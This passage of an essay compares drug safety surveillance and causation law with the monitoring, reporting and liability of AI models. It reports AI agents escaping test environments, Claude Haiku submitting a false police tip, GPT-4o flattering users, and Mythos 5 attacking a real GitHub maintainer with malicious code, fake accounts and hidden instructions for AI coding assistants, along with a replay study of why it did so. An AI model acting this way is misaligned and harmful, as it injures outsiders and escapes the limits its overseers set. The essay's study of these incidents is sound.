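With so many cases missing, regulators can't calculate how often a drug causes a harm. They can, however, check whether a harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one drug. This is disproportionality analysis. Suppose a database contains the following reports (the numbers are invented):

| | Liver failure | All other reactions | Total reports |
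|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

In a hypothetical example, liver failure accounts for 3% of reports about a new drug (30 of 1,000) and 0.5% of reports about other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is therefore 6 (3% divided by 0.5%). *Real-world study of adverse events associated with sodium zirconium cyclosilicate* lists the usual thresholds for a signal: at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the numbers depart from what chance would produce, and in this example it is about 125. The drug meets all three thresholds, so an analyst would investigate it even without knowing anything about its chemistry.

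The table counts reports, not patients, so a ratio of 6 doesn't mean that the drug makes liver failure six times as likely. If a television programme about the drug prompts another 1,000 people to report rashes, liver failure will make up only 30 of 2,000 reports, and the ratio will fall to 3 even though the drug is as dangerous as before. Studies that use the method, such as *Uveitis in Patients with Inflammatory Bowel Disease*, therefore use it to identify suspected harms, not to prove cause.

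### Vioxx

Vioxx, Merck's brand of rofecoxib, came from the discovery of how aspirin works. It blocks COX-2 but largely spares COX-1, so it was meant to relieve pain without harming the stomach. The FDA approved it in May 1999. Merck compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in the VIGOR trial of 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved the rate of serious stomach and gut damage. However, 0.5% of Vioxx users had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of naproxen users.

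The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The researchers suggested that naproxen protected the heart as aspirin does, by reducing thromboxane, a substance that makes blood clot. Pharmacologists also had a mechanism by which Vioxx could cause heart attacks. It blocks COX-2, which reduces prostacyclin, a substance that helps prevent clots. Knowing the drug's target therefore didn't settle the question, and having a respectable theory about naproxen made it easier to discount the heart attacks. To explain the results, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does, and this should have counted against the theory.

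The FDA received the VIGOR results in June 2000, and the label gained a warning about heart attacks and strokes in April 2002. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* describes scientists' complaints that the agency had asked only for label precautions when it should have demanded more trials. In September 2004 another trial found more heart attacks and strokes with Vioxx than with a placebo after 18 months of treatment, and Merck withdrew the drug that month. More than 80 million people had taken it. *Educating Health Professionals about Drug and Device Promotion* cites an estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious coronary disease in the United States alone. Merck denies wrongdoing. Writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) said it had given balanced information about the drug's benefits and risks.

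Doctors' reports gave almost no warning about Vioxx. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* (Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues, 2018) found that VigiBase received its first report of a heart attack linked to the drug in late 2003. The reports did not produce a statistical signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug's withdrawal. Of the 2,422 heart attacks eventually reported, 93% had happened before the withdrawal. Heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis, so a doctor who saw one had little reason to suspect a painkiller.

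Patadia and colleagues also searched the health records of some 30 million people in four European countries. They could see the link by the third quarter of 2000, when heart attacks were 4.5 times as frequent during Vioxx use as at other times. This method didn't correct for differences between users and non-users, and getting access to the data might have taken another six to twelve months. Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) analyzed British records more carefully in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, counting strokes and heart failure as well as heart attacks. They found a signal after three years of sales when they compared patients with other Vioxx users, and after two years when they compared each patient's prescriptions just before the event with the same patient's earlier ones.

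Both teams knew which drug and which harm to look for. An analyst in 2000 would have had to pick this signal out of thousands of combinations of drugs and harms, many of which would have raised false alarms. Comparing the same patients at different times may also exaggerate the risk of a new drug, because people are more likely to be taking it at the later time anyway. But the records could have given regulators a good reason to demand a placebo-controlled trial years sooner.

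### What regulators can do about a harm

Safety problems are often discovered after a drug is approved. Nicholas Downing and colleagues, writing in *JAMA* in 2017, tracked 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. For 71 of them (32%), the agency or the manufacturer later took at least one serious safety action. The 123 actions were 3 withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US label) and 59 safety announcements. The first action for a drug typically came about four years after approval.

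The share is higher for cancer drugs that the FDA approved early, on preliminary evidence. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* reports safety actions for 36 of 52 such drugs (69%), though that count also includes ordinary new warnings. These figures partly measure how well a country monitors drugs for harms, since a country that never looked would record none.

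Regulators can act on what they find because the law gives them several powers:

- Compulsory reporting: in the United States, a company must report a serious and unexpected reaction within 15 days, whether or not it believes that its drug was responsible.
- Label changes: the FDA can order a new warning. British regulators can also restrict a drug's indications or make it available only on prescription, as *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries* describes.
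- Required studies: the FDA can make a company keep studying its drug after approval. *Postmarketing commitments for novel drugs and biologics* found such a requirement for 97 of the 110 new drugs approved from 2009 to 2012.
- Withdrawal: the FDA can revoke its approval, though companies often stop selling a drug before it does, as Merck did.

In 2002, the FDA had to negotiate with Merck over Vioxx's heart attack warning because the agency could not order a label change. Partly because of Vioxx, Congress gave it that power in 2007, along with the power to order safety studies.

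### Reporting harms from AI

Lawmakers have begun to require developers of the most powerful AI models to report incidents. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) describes New York's rules, and *The EU can now inspect AI models* (The Next Web, 2026) describes the European penalties.

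| Law | What developers must report | Deadline | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | "critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | "critical safety incidents" | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation |
| EU AI Act | "serious incidents" | without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

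The deadlines are as short as those for medicines, but California's definition of a critical safety incident is much narrower. Roughly, an incident occurs when someone dies or is injured because a developer lost control of a model or a thief took its weights, when a catastrophic risk becomes real, or when a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A drug company that heard of one patient's unexpected suicide would have to tell the FDA, but a developer whose chatbot encouraged one user to commit suicide would not normally have to tell California. The European definition is closer to the medical one, because it includes a single death and serious harm to one person's health.

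Lawmakers weakened SB 53 after the industry lobbied against it, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), and Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. OpenAI itself asked California to expand the law, according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). In September, Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a tougher bill two years earlier, ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations, according to *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (Kuang, 2026). In November, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading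 AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced the next steps towards mandatory standards.

Laws that cover only disasters will not produce a database like VigiBase. Disproportionality analysis needs thousands of reports, mostly of lesser harms, sorted into agreed categories. This analysis would also miss any harm that all the leading models cause equally often. If they all encouraged delusions at the same rate, for example, no model would stand out.

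AI developers could find harms after release better than drug companies do, if they were required to. Merck never saw the patients who took Vioxx, but a company that runs a model on its own computers can record everything the model does. Such records are closer to the health databases that could have exposed Vioxx than to doctors' occasional reports, but someone has to read them for them to be useful.

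### A false tip to the police

A small case from Philadelphia shows how long it can take to find a harm after release and act on it. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On one of them, a page the city's police use to collect information about unsolved murders, the model submitted a false tip. CBS News's *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reported that Anthropic told the police on October 7. The police called the 81-day delay unacceptable.

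The tip was marked as spam and probably did little damage. But the police had no way of knowing that an AI model had written it, and only Anthropic could make the connection. People harmed by a model may never learn that a model was involved, whereas a patient with a rash knows which tablets she took. Anthropic had set the model's task, so it didn't have to search private conversations to find the error. SB 53 probably did not require a report, because nobody was hurt and no catastrophe was imminent. Anthropic published an account of this and similar cases two days after it told the police, and it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

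### Inspectors and investigators

The European Commission has the strongest powers over general-purpose models. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models itself, and order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Reuters reported on December 4, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the escaped agents, perhaps that month. Some lawyers think the law doesn't apply to these incidents, because it exempts research and testing before a model's release. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the dispute may depend on whether an agent that breaks out of a test has entered those conditions. Drug law has no comparable gap, because the FDA supervises trials long before a drug goes on sale.

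In the United States, outsiders get access to the internal workings of AI companies mainly by agreement with the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access similar to that of its employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups are allowed to publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

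Embedded evaluators can see failures that would never appear in an incident report. They might have noticed the false tip sooner if their work had covered that kind of test. But METR can only publish what it finds, and the companies decide whether to renew the arrangement. A bank examiner, by contrast, works for a government that can fine or close the bank.

### Proposals for an FDA for AI

The idea of regulating algorithms like drugs predates ChatGPT. In *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), the lawyer Andrew Tutt argued that courts would be too slow and too poorly informed to control complex algorithms. He proposed a federal agency that would sort algorithms by how well people can predict and explain them, set testing standards, and require the most dangerous ones to be approved before sale. He used the FDA as a model because it already handles products whose effects are hard to foresee.

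In *Safe before sale* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, applied the idea to foundation models, its term for general-purpose models on which other companies build products. The institute wanted developers to be required to show, at each of several checkpoints during a model's development and release, that the model was safe enough. It also wanted the regulator to see the developer's data and to keep monitoring the model after release. It valued the FDA partly because a regulator that reviews every company's evidence gradually learns more than any one company knows.

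Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who wrote a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell doubt that approval before sale would transfer easily to AI. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), they argue that a regulator needs a stable product to approve, and that it is unclear whether that product is the model, an updated version or another company's application built on it. Nobody can assign sensible probabilities to some of the worst harms. Harm may also spread to people who never used the model, or occur before the developer releases it. The FDA could demand controlled trials in 1962 because researchers already knew how to run them, whereas tests for AI models are still unreliable.

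These are good reasons not to copy the FDA's approval process, and the escaped agents show that harm before release is a real risk. But the same reasons count much less against surveillance. A regulator can require a developer to report every death, preserve its records and investigate suspicious patterns without first defining what it means for a general-purpose model to "work". It could also start with a crude system, as the Yellow Card scheme did, and improve the categories as reports arrive.

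Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed legislation in November 2026 that combines both approaches. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block dangerous training. It also proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. The power to block training resembles the FDA's power to stop a company from starting human trials, and it addresses part of Carpenter and Ezell's objection because it applies before release.

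The waiting period looks short by medical standards, since the first serious safety step in Downing's study typically came after about four years. Developers can gather evidence much faster than drug companies, because millions of people may use a model in its first week, but they also have to notice what it shows. If a 60-day wait had begun on the day of the false tip, it would have ended three weeks before the police heard about the tip.

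David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The suspicion is reasonable, because established companies can afford compliance staff that a new competitor can't, and a chief executive who helps write the rules may write them to suit his company. Medicine offers some support too, since companies' fees pay for much of the FDA's drug review. However, Amodei's rules would apply to frontier laboratories, including his own, and his interest in the outcome doesn't show that the rules are wrong. Congress could reduce the risk of capture by funding the regulator publicly and letting it hire its own evaluators.

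### Recalling a model

A developer can recall a model it hosts faster than any company can recall a drug. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that led GPT-4o to flatter users and endorse bad ideas. Users complained, and on April 28 the company began to reverse the update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI wrote that its automated tests and small user trials had looked good, although some expert testers had felt the model was slightly off. The company could restore the earlier version without knowing how the weights produced the flattery.

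A recall may take away something people value. Heinley wrote that many Vioxx patients had found no other medicine that worked for them. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored access for paying subscribers within days. A regulator that orders a recall has to weigh such losses, and it will have trouble even listing them for a general-purpose model.

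Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can keep running them or upload them elsewhere, even if the developer deletes the files from its own page. In August 2024 the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from the main site where people share models. Other users soon posted copies, and people continued to build on it. Recalled tablets can also stay in bathroom cabinets for years, but they eventually run out or expire. Model files do not, and anyone who has them can copy them easily and train the model further to remove its safeguards.

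A government could still order large hosting sites to take down the files, forbid companies to sell services that use the model, and require the developer to warn known customers. The Commission's recall power probably covers these measures within the EU. They would stop most commercial use, but would do little to stop a person who runs the model privately, and even less to stop one who wants it because it is dangerous. The developer also has no record of what private copies do, so it may never learn of the harm that would justify a recall.

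Testing before release therefore has to find some of the harms in a downloadable model that surveillance would find later in a medicine. A regulator may accept some uncertainty about a hosted model because the developer can fix or withdraw it later, but it has good reason to ask for stronger evidence before the same developer publishes the weights.

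## Proving that a drug or a model caused the harm

A patient who sues a drug company in the United States usually has to prove both general causation, meaning that the drug can cause this kind of harm in people, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this patient's harm. Merck's trials are good evidence that Vioxx can cause heart attacks, but a 70-year-old smoker who had a heart attack while taking it might have had one anyway.

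Neither kind of proof requires a mechanism. For general causation, lawyers mostly rely on the same evidence as regulators, which is randomized trials and studies that compare people who took the drug with people who did not. For specific causation, doctors testify about timing and about the other causes they have ruled out, and statisticians sometimes calculate the probability that the drug caused the harm.

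The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who with Richard Doll linked smoking to lung cancer, argued in a 1965 lecture that nobody should insist on a mechanism before accepting that one thing causes another. He listed nine things to consider before treating a statistical association as cause and effect, including its strength, whether it recurs in different populations, and whether disease increases with dose. Biological plausibility was also on the list, but Hill called it "a feature I am convinced we cannot demand", because what seems plausible depends on the biology of the day. He recalled a nineteenth-century essayist who had ridiculed the idea, now known to be correct, that a ship's passenger could catch typhus from vermin on the bodies of the sick. Hill did want a causal claim to fit the known facts about a disease, so a conflict with known biology can still count against the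 claim.

### From a group's risk to one patient

In an American civil case, the plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely true than not, which many courts interpret as a probability above 50%. Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 people develop a disease without a drug and 20 in every 10,000 develop it with the drug. Ten of the 20 patients would have fallen ill anyway. If nothing distinguishes those ten from the other ten, the probability that the drug caused any one patient's illness is 10/20, or 50%. In general, this probability is (RR − 1)/RR, where RR is the relative risk, or the risk with the drug divided by the risk without it. In this example, RR is 2.

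A relative risk of 1.5 implies a 33% probability that the drug caused an exposed patient's harm, and a relative risk of 3 implies 67%. McBride's malformation rates, about 20% with thalidomide and 1.5% without it, imply more than 90%. In the placebo-controlled trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, heart attacks, strokes and similar events were 1.92 times as frequent with the drug. That implies 48%, just short of the more than 50% a plaintiff needs.

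The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- The study measured the drug's effect, and not some other difference between the people who took it and those who did not.
- The plaintiff resembles the people in the study in dose, length of treatment and other risks.
- The drug only adds cases. It does not prevent some while causing others, or bring forward illnesses that people would have had later.

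The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins showed in the 1980s that the formula's result depends heavily on the last assumption. Suppose 10 people in a group would have a heart attack within five years without a drug, and the drug makes each of these attacks happen two years sooner and causes five more. After five years, researchers count 15 attacks among users and 10 in a similar group of non-users. The formula gives 33%, although the drug affected all 15 patients. A relative risk below 2, such as the 1.5 in this example, therefore doesn't show that a drug probably made no difference to a patient.

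The usual objection to the formula is that it describes a group, while a court has to decide about an individual. If 15 users fall ill and 10 would have done so without the drug, the formula gives all 15 the same 33% probability that the drug caused their illness, whatever their medical histories. The objection is sound, but evidence about the individual can often improve the estimate. Suppose a rare mutation accounts for 6 of the 10 cases that would have occurred anyway. If a test shows that the plaintiff doesn't carry the mutation, she belongs to a group of about nine patients, five of whom the drug made ill. The probability that the drug caused her illness rises to 56%, and calculating it doesn't require knowing how the drug causes harm.

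A fixed threshold also produces odd results. At a relative risk of 1.9, a company causes 9 of every 19 cases and pays for none of them, while at 2.1 it causes 11 of every 21 and pays for all of them.

### Bendectin

Merrell Dow sold Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness, until 1983. Jason Daubert and Eric Schuller claimed that their limbs were malformed because their mothers had taken the drug. Judge Alex Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court wrote in 1991 that their evidence was mainly expert opinion based on laboratory and animal work. Their experts also pointed to the drug's chemical structure and recalculated data from published studies. The company's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that Bendectin caused malformations. The law professor Samuel Gross, in *Substance and Form in Scientific Evidence*,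 notes that the plaintiffs had eight experts but considers the case, on its face, about as easy as any the Supreme Court gets.

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993), the US Supreme Court ruled that a federal judge must check that an expert's method is reliable before a jury hears the expert. The judge may consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether it has passed peer review, how often it goes wrong and whether other scientists accept it, but the Court did not list knowledge of a mechanism among these factors.

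The Supreme Court sent the case back, and Kozinski's court ruled for the company again in 1995. In his opinion, reprinted in the Environmental Law Reporter (1995), Kozinski accepted that scientists did not know how any chemical produces limb defects, but wrote that this ignorance is "not always fatal to a plaintiff's claim". He reasoned that if 50 people who ate at the same restaurant fall ill that night, we can blame the food even if none of it is left to test. But the plaintiffs needed statistical evidence of this kind. Limb defects occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 births, so the plaintiffs had to show a rate of more than 2 in 1,000 among the children of mothers who took Bendectin. None of their experts claimed that the drug more than doubled the risk.

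The plaintiffs had evidence of how Bendectin might cause birth defects but no good evidence that it did so in people. The courts' preference for evidence of outcomes over theory seems right after what CAST revealed about heart-rhythm drugs, but it can be hard on plaintiffs. By a standard calculation, researchers need about 23,500 births in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the rate of a defect from 1 to 2 in 1,000. Enough pregnant women took Bendectin for studies of that size, but when few take a drug, an injured child may lose in court because nobody could collect the data.

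### A vaccine and a disputed link

European courts have sometimes accepted weaker evidence. A Frenchman, Mr W, received hepatitis B injections between December 1998 and July 1999. His first symptoms of multiple sclerosis appeared in August 1999, and he died in 2011. He and his family sued the manufacturer. According to Allen & Overy's *CJEU vaccine ruling*, the Paris Court of Appeal refused to find a causal link, and France's highest civil court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether such a link could be proved without scientific agreement.

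In *N. W and Others v Sanofi Pasteur MSD and Others* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a court could find that a vaccine caused a disease, even when medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link, if the evidence was "serious, specific and consistent". Three facts might together be enough: the disease followed soon after vaccination, neither the patient nor the family had any history of it, and a significant number of similar cases had been reported. But a national rule may not treat causation as proved whenever these facts are present. The judge has to weigh them in each case, and the burden of proof stays with the patient.

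Some legal scholars objected that the ruling distorted science and might encourage distrust of vaccines. A rough calculation supports the first objection. Suppose a country vaccinates 20 million adults and 5 in 100,000 adults develop multiple sclerosis each year. About 80 people will have their first symptoms within a month of an injection by coincidence alone. Most of them, like most people with the disease, will have no family history of it, and publicity will increase the number of reports.

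The three facts bear mainly on specific causation, and they are weak evidence without some reason to believe that the vaccine can cause the disease at all. Miguel Hernán and colleagues found about three times the usual risk in British records in 2004, but several other teams found no increase. Under the formula, Hernán's figure gives a probability of 68%, and the other teams' figures give roughly zero. A judge choosing between them has to assess the studies, and a plausible story about the immune system would not settle which is right.

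### Stopping and restarting a drug

Doctors can sometimes test specific causation on the patient. They stop the drug to see whether the symptom goes away (a dechallenge), and may restart it to see whether the symptom returns (a rechallenge). If a rash clears up when a patient stops an antibiotic and returns when she restarts it, the antibiotic very probably caused the rash. In 1981 Claudio Naranjo and colleagues published a scale of ten questions, none of them about mechanism, that doctors still use to judge suspected drug reactions. The scale adds one point if the symptom goes away in a dechallenge and two if it returns in a rechallenge.

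Rechallenge works best if neither doctor nor patient knows when the drug has been restarted. In a British trial published in 2020, Frances Wood and colleagues recruited 60 people who had stopped taking cholesterol-lowering statins because of side effects. The participants spent some months on a statin, some on a placebo and some on no tablets, in random order, and rated their symptoms daily. The average symptom score was 8.0 without tablets, 15.4 on the placebo and 16.3 on the statin. Most participants did feel worse when they took tablets, but the statin itself accounted for only about a tenth of the average increase in symptoms.

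Rechallenge, which means giving the patient the drug again, can't test whether the drug caused a death or a child's malformed limb, and doctors rarely risk it after a serious reaction. Multiple sclerosis symptoms come and go on their own, so improvement after a patient stops a drug is weak evidence that the drug caused them. The patient also changes between the two doses; for example, an allergic reaction to the first may make her more sensitive to the second.

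### Replaying the July 2026 incident

A developer can rechallenge a model far more easily than a doctor can rechallenge a patient. If the developer has kept the model's weights and a record of its inputs, it can rerun the model from any point hundreds of times, changing one thing each time. No run affects the next, and a simulation puts nobody at risk.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, used this method after a serious incident. In July 2026 it gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and other models a hacking exercise that required them to retrieve hidden text from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on and some safeguards off. Its *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 attacked an uninvolved software maintainer on the public site GitHub. It submitted malicious code to the maintainer's project,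 created fake accounts to press for the code's approval, and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants. According to AISI (2026), no real-world harm resulted.

The model may have acted this way because it was misinformed. On a long task, the software periodically condenses the record into a summary, and the model continues from that summary. In this run, the summary described real people as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They recreated the summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code, replaced the misleading words with neutral ones, and added between 0 and 16 clarifications. Some gave facts, such as that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise. Others stated outright that the maintainer was outside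 the permitted targets and that an attack would affect real people.

The researchers let Mythos 5 continue 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, with another program simulating the internet. With all 16 clarifications in place, it continued the attack every time. When the researchers asked it directly about the situation, it began to answer more often than not, at about four clarifications, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. When they added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

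The attack continued after the researchers removed its suspected cause, bad information in the summary, so that information was evidently not what kept it going. An explicit ban made a large difference. With 25 runs, the results are consistent with a true attack rate of at least 89% without the ban and about 3% to 31% with it. The replay can't show why the model chose the maintainer, because it starts after the model had already posted a bug report containing a trap.

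Järviniemi and colleagues also tested Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, from the same starting point, and it never continued the attack. This suggests that the cause lay partly in Mythos 5 and not only in the exercise. However, Opus 5.5 also recognised more often that its alignment might be under test, which could explain some of the difference. The results for Mythos 5 are easier to interpret, because only 9% of its replays show it considering that its tools might be simulated.

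Much remains unexplained. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. All 15 kinds of invalid argument the researchers identified favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The model also became more likely to say the maintainer was not real as the attack went on. In 18 of 25 runs, another model judged that what Mythos 5 had seen during that time suggested the maintainer was real.

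AISI suspects that training rewarded the model for reasoning towards whatever conclusion helped it finish the task. AISI could not test this because it lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. It also could not tell whether newer Anthropic models attacked less because they were better aligned or because they recognised that they were being tested.

The replays are good evidence of which circumstances kept this attack going, and the researchers obtained it without interpreting the model's weights. They also read the model's written reasoning, which they called crucial, but it was an unreliable guide to what drove the behaviour. An investigator who had only asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer might have concluded that it would stop once it understood the person was real.

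### Compared with what

The formula for the probability of causation compares people who took a drug with people who did not. For a model, the right comparison is less obvious. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 invented hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs. The table applies the formula to that figure, using three other models as the comparison.

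| Comparison model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Relative risk for Mythos 5 | Probability that the choice of model made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 1.9 | 47% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 7.5 | 87% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 60 | 98% |

A plaintiff would prefer the last row and a defendant the first. The figures are also uncertain. Opus 4.8 ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs, so its true rate may be higher. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning fabricated results. But better measurements would not settle which row a court should use. If the comparison is with using no model, the model caused everything it did, including whatever a careful human expert would have done in its place.

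The exercises are more straightforward as evidence of general causation. They show that Mythos 5 can and often does behave this way, and that the July attack was not a freak event.

### Harms that pass through a person's choices

Many harms from language models depend on what a person does after reading an answer. Replaying the conversation can show whether the model would give the same bad advice again and whether a different instruction would have prevented that advice, but not what the reader would have done with better advice. The families now suing chatbot companies over suicides face this problem, and more access to the model would not solve it.

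Each uncertain step lowers the overall probability. Suppose a court is 90% sure that a fault in the model produced a message and, if it did, 50% sure that the reader would not have harmed himself without the message. The probability that the fault caused the injury is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%.

In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on a placebo, and none died by suicide. Nobody could explain how the drugs would lead a young person to think about suicide, but because the trials had assigned patients at random, the FDA could treat the drugs as a cause and required a boxed warning. But a doubled risk means that, for any one patient who had suicidal thoughts or behaviour while taking the drug, the chance that the drug caused them is about 50%.

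An AI developer could run comparable experiments, since it can give different versions of a model to randomly chosen groups of users. It could not ethically give one group a version it believed to be dangerous, but it could compare two versions it was willing to release anyway. It would then need to find out what happened to the users, and it usually has no way to learn about deaths and hospital admissions. Without random assignment, researchers who found more suicides among heavy chatbot users would have trouble separating the chatbot's influence from the effect of the loneliness that led people to use it.

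### Missing logs and retired versions

Replay also depends on someone having kept the right records. A user may have deleted the conversation, and a person who runs a downloaded model at home may never have saved it. Even with a complete transcript, an investigator trying to reproduce an answer also needs the exact version of the model, the company's hidden instructions, any filters, any stored information about the user that the model drew on, and the web pages it retrieved, which may have changed since.

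To preserve evidence, US drug rules require manufacturers to keep a sample of every batch for a year after it expires. Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists, which goes further than the drug rule but is voluntary. The weights also don't include most of the other evidence an investigator would need.

A company can hold records of an incident without noticing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during tests. The company had found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the fourth case, from January, was discovered only in August, when staff were collecting material for METR. Anthropic then widened the search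 to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no further cases of similar severity. An injured person outside the company could not have run these searches.

### The EU's new rules of evidence

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, deals with this imbalance between companies and the people they injure. No court has applied it yet, because it covers only products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, a date that the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) moved forward by a day. According to the text published by the Council of the EU, the injured person must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but Articles 9 and 10 make this easier.

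Under Article 9, a claimant who has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible can have the court order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The request must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the material in an easily understandable form, which matters for a log of several million lines. The article clearly covers existing transcripts and test results. It is uncertain whether a court could also order the company to run new replays, because those results don't exist yet.

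Article 10 sets out when a court must presume what the claimant has not proved:

| What has been shown | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The product was defective |
| An obvious malfunction caused the damage in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
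| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Despite disclosure, proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link, or both |

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Recital 46 in the directive's preamble, which guides judges but does not bind them, adds that a product without a legally required means of logging breaks the safety rules. A missing log can therefore help the claimant, but only where another law requires logging. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logging mainly for systems it classes as high-risk, and most chatbots are not in that class.

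Recital 48 explains what "excessively difficult" means. It gives two examples of a complex causal link in the same sentence: the link between a pharmaceutical product and the onset of a health condition, and a link whose proof "would require the claimant to explain the inner workings of an AI system". It also lists machine learning as an example of complex technology. A claimant has to argue that proof is too difficult but need not prove the difficulty, and she does not have to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they make proof harder.

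EU lawmakers thus treated unexplained drugs and unexplained models as the same kind of problem for an injured person. They decided that a claimant should not lose merely because she can't explain how the product harmed her, though they did not declare mechanisms irrelevant. Germany already takes a similar approach in some drug cases, where it presumes causation.

The claimant still has to show that the defect is a "likely" cause, and the directive doesn't give a percentage. The recital contrasts "likely" with the "high degree of probability" that national courts often require, so the change should help claimants most where the national standard is strict. A relative risk of 1.5, which implies a 33% probability of causation, might or might not be enough. Human choices also remain a difficulty under the directive. Under Article 13, a company's liability is not reduced because a third party's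 act contributed to the damage, but it may be reduced or eliminated if the injured person was at fault.

The directive covers defective products, so a person who sues for negligence depends on national rules. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help in such cases. In the proposal, reproduced by EU Monitor, the Commission warned that AI's opacity and autonomous behaviour could make it excessively difficult or even impossible to prove fault and causation. It withdrew the proposal in 2025, according to Bird & Bird's *AI Liability in light of the new 2024 PLD*.

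*The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives* (Grozdanovski, 2024) disputes that the law can work around opacity, arguing that causal explanations of AI-related harm require explainable AI. The AISI investigation is evidence against the strongest version of this view, since replay showed that one instruction mattered and that a suspected cause did not. But a legal presumption only decides who loses when the cause remains unknown, and does not show how to prevent further injuries.

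Presumptions also put some of the burden of opacity on the developer. A company that can't explain its model will have to rebut the claim with experiments, for instance by showing that the model gives safe advice in hundreds of replays of the same conversation. This will be much harder for a company that has deleted the old version or never recorded the model's inputs.

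## Deciding who is liable when nobody understood the product

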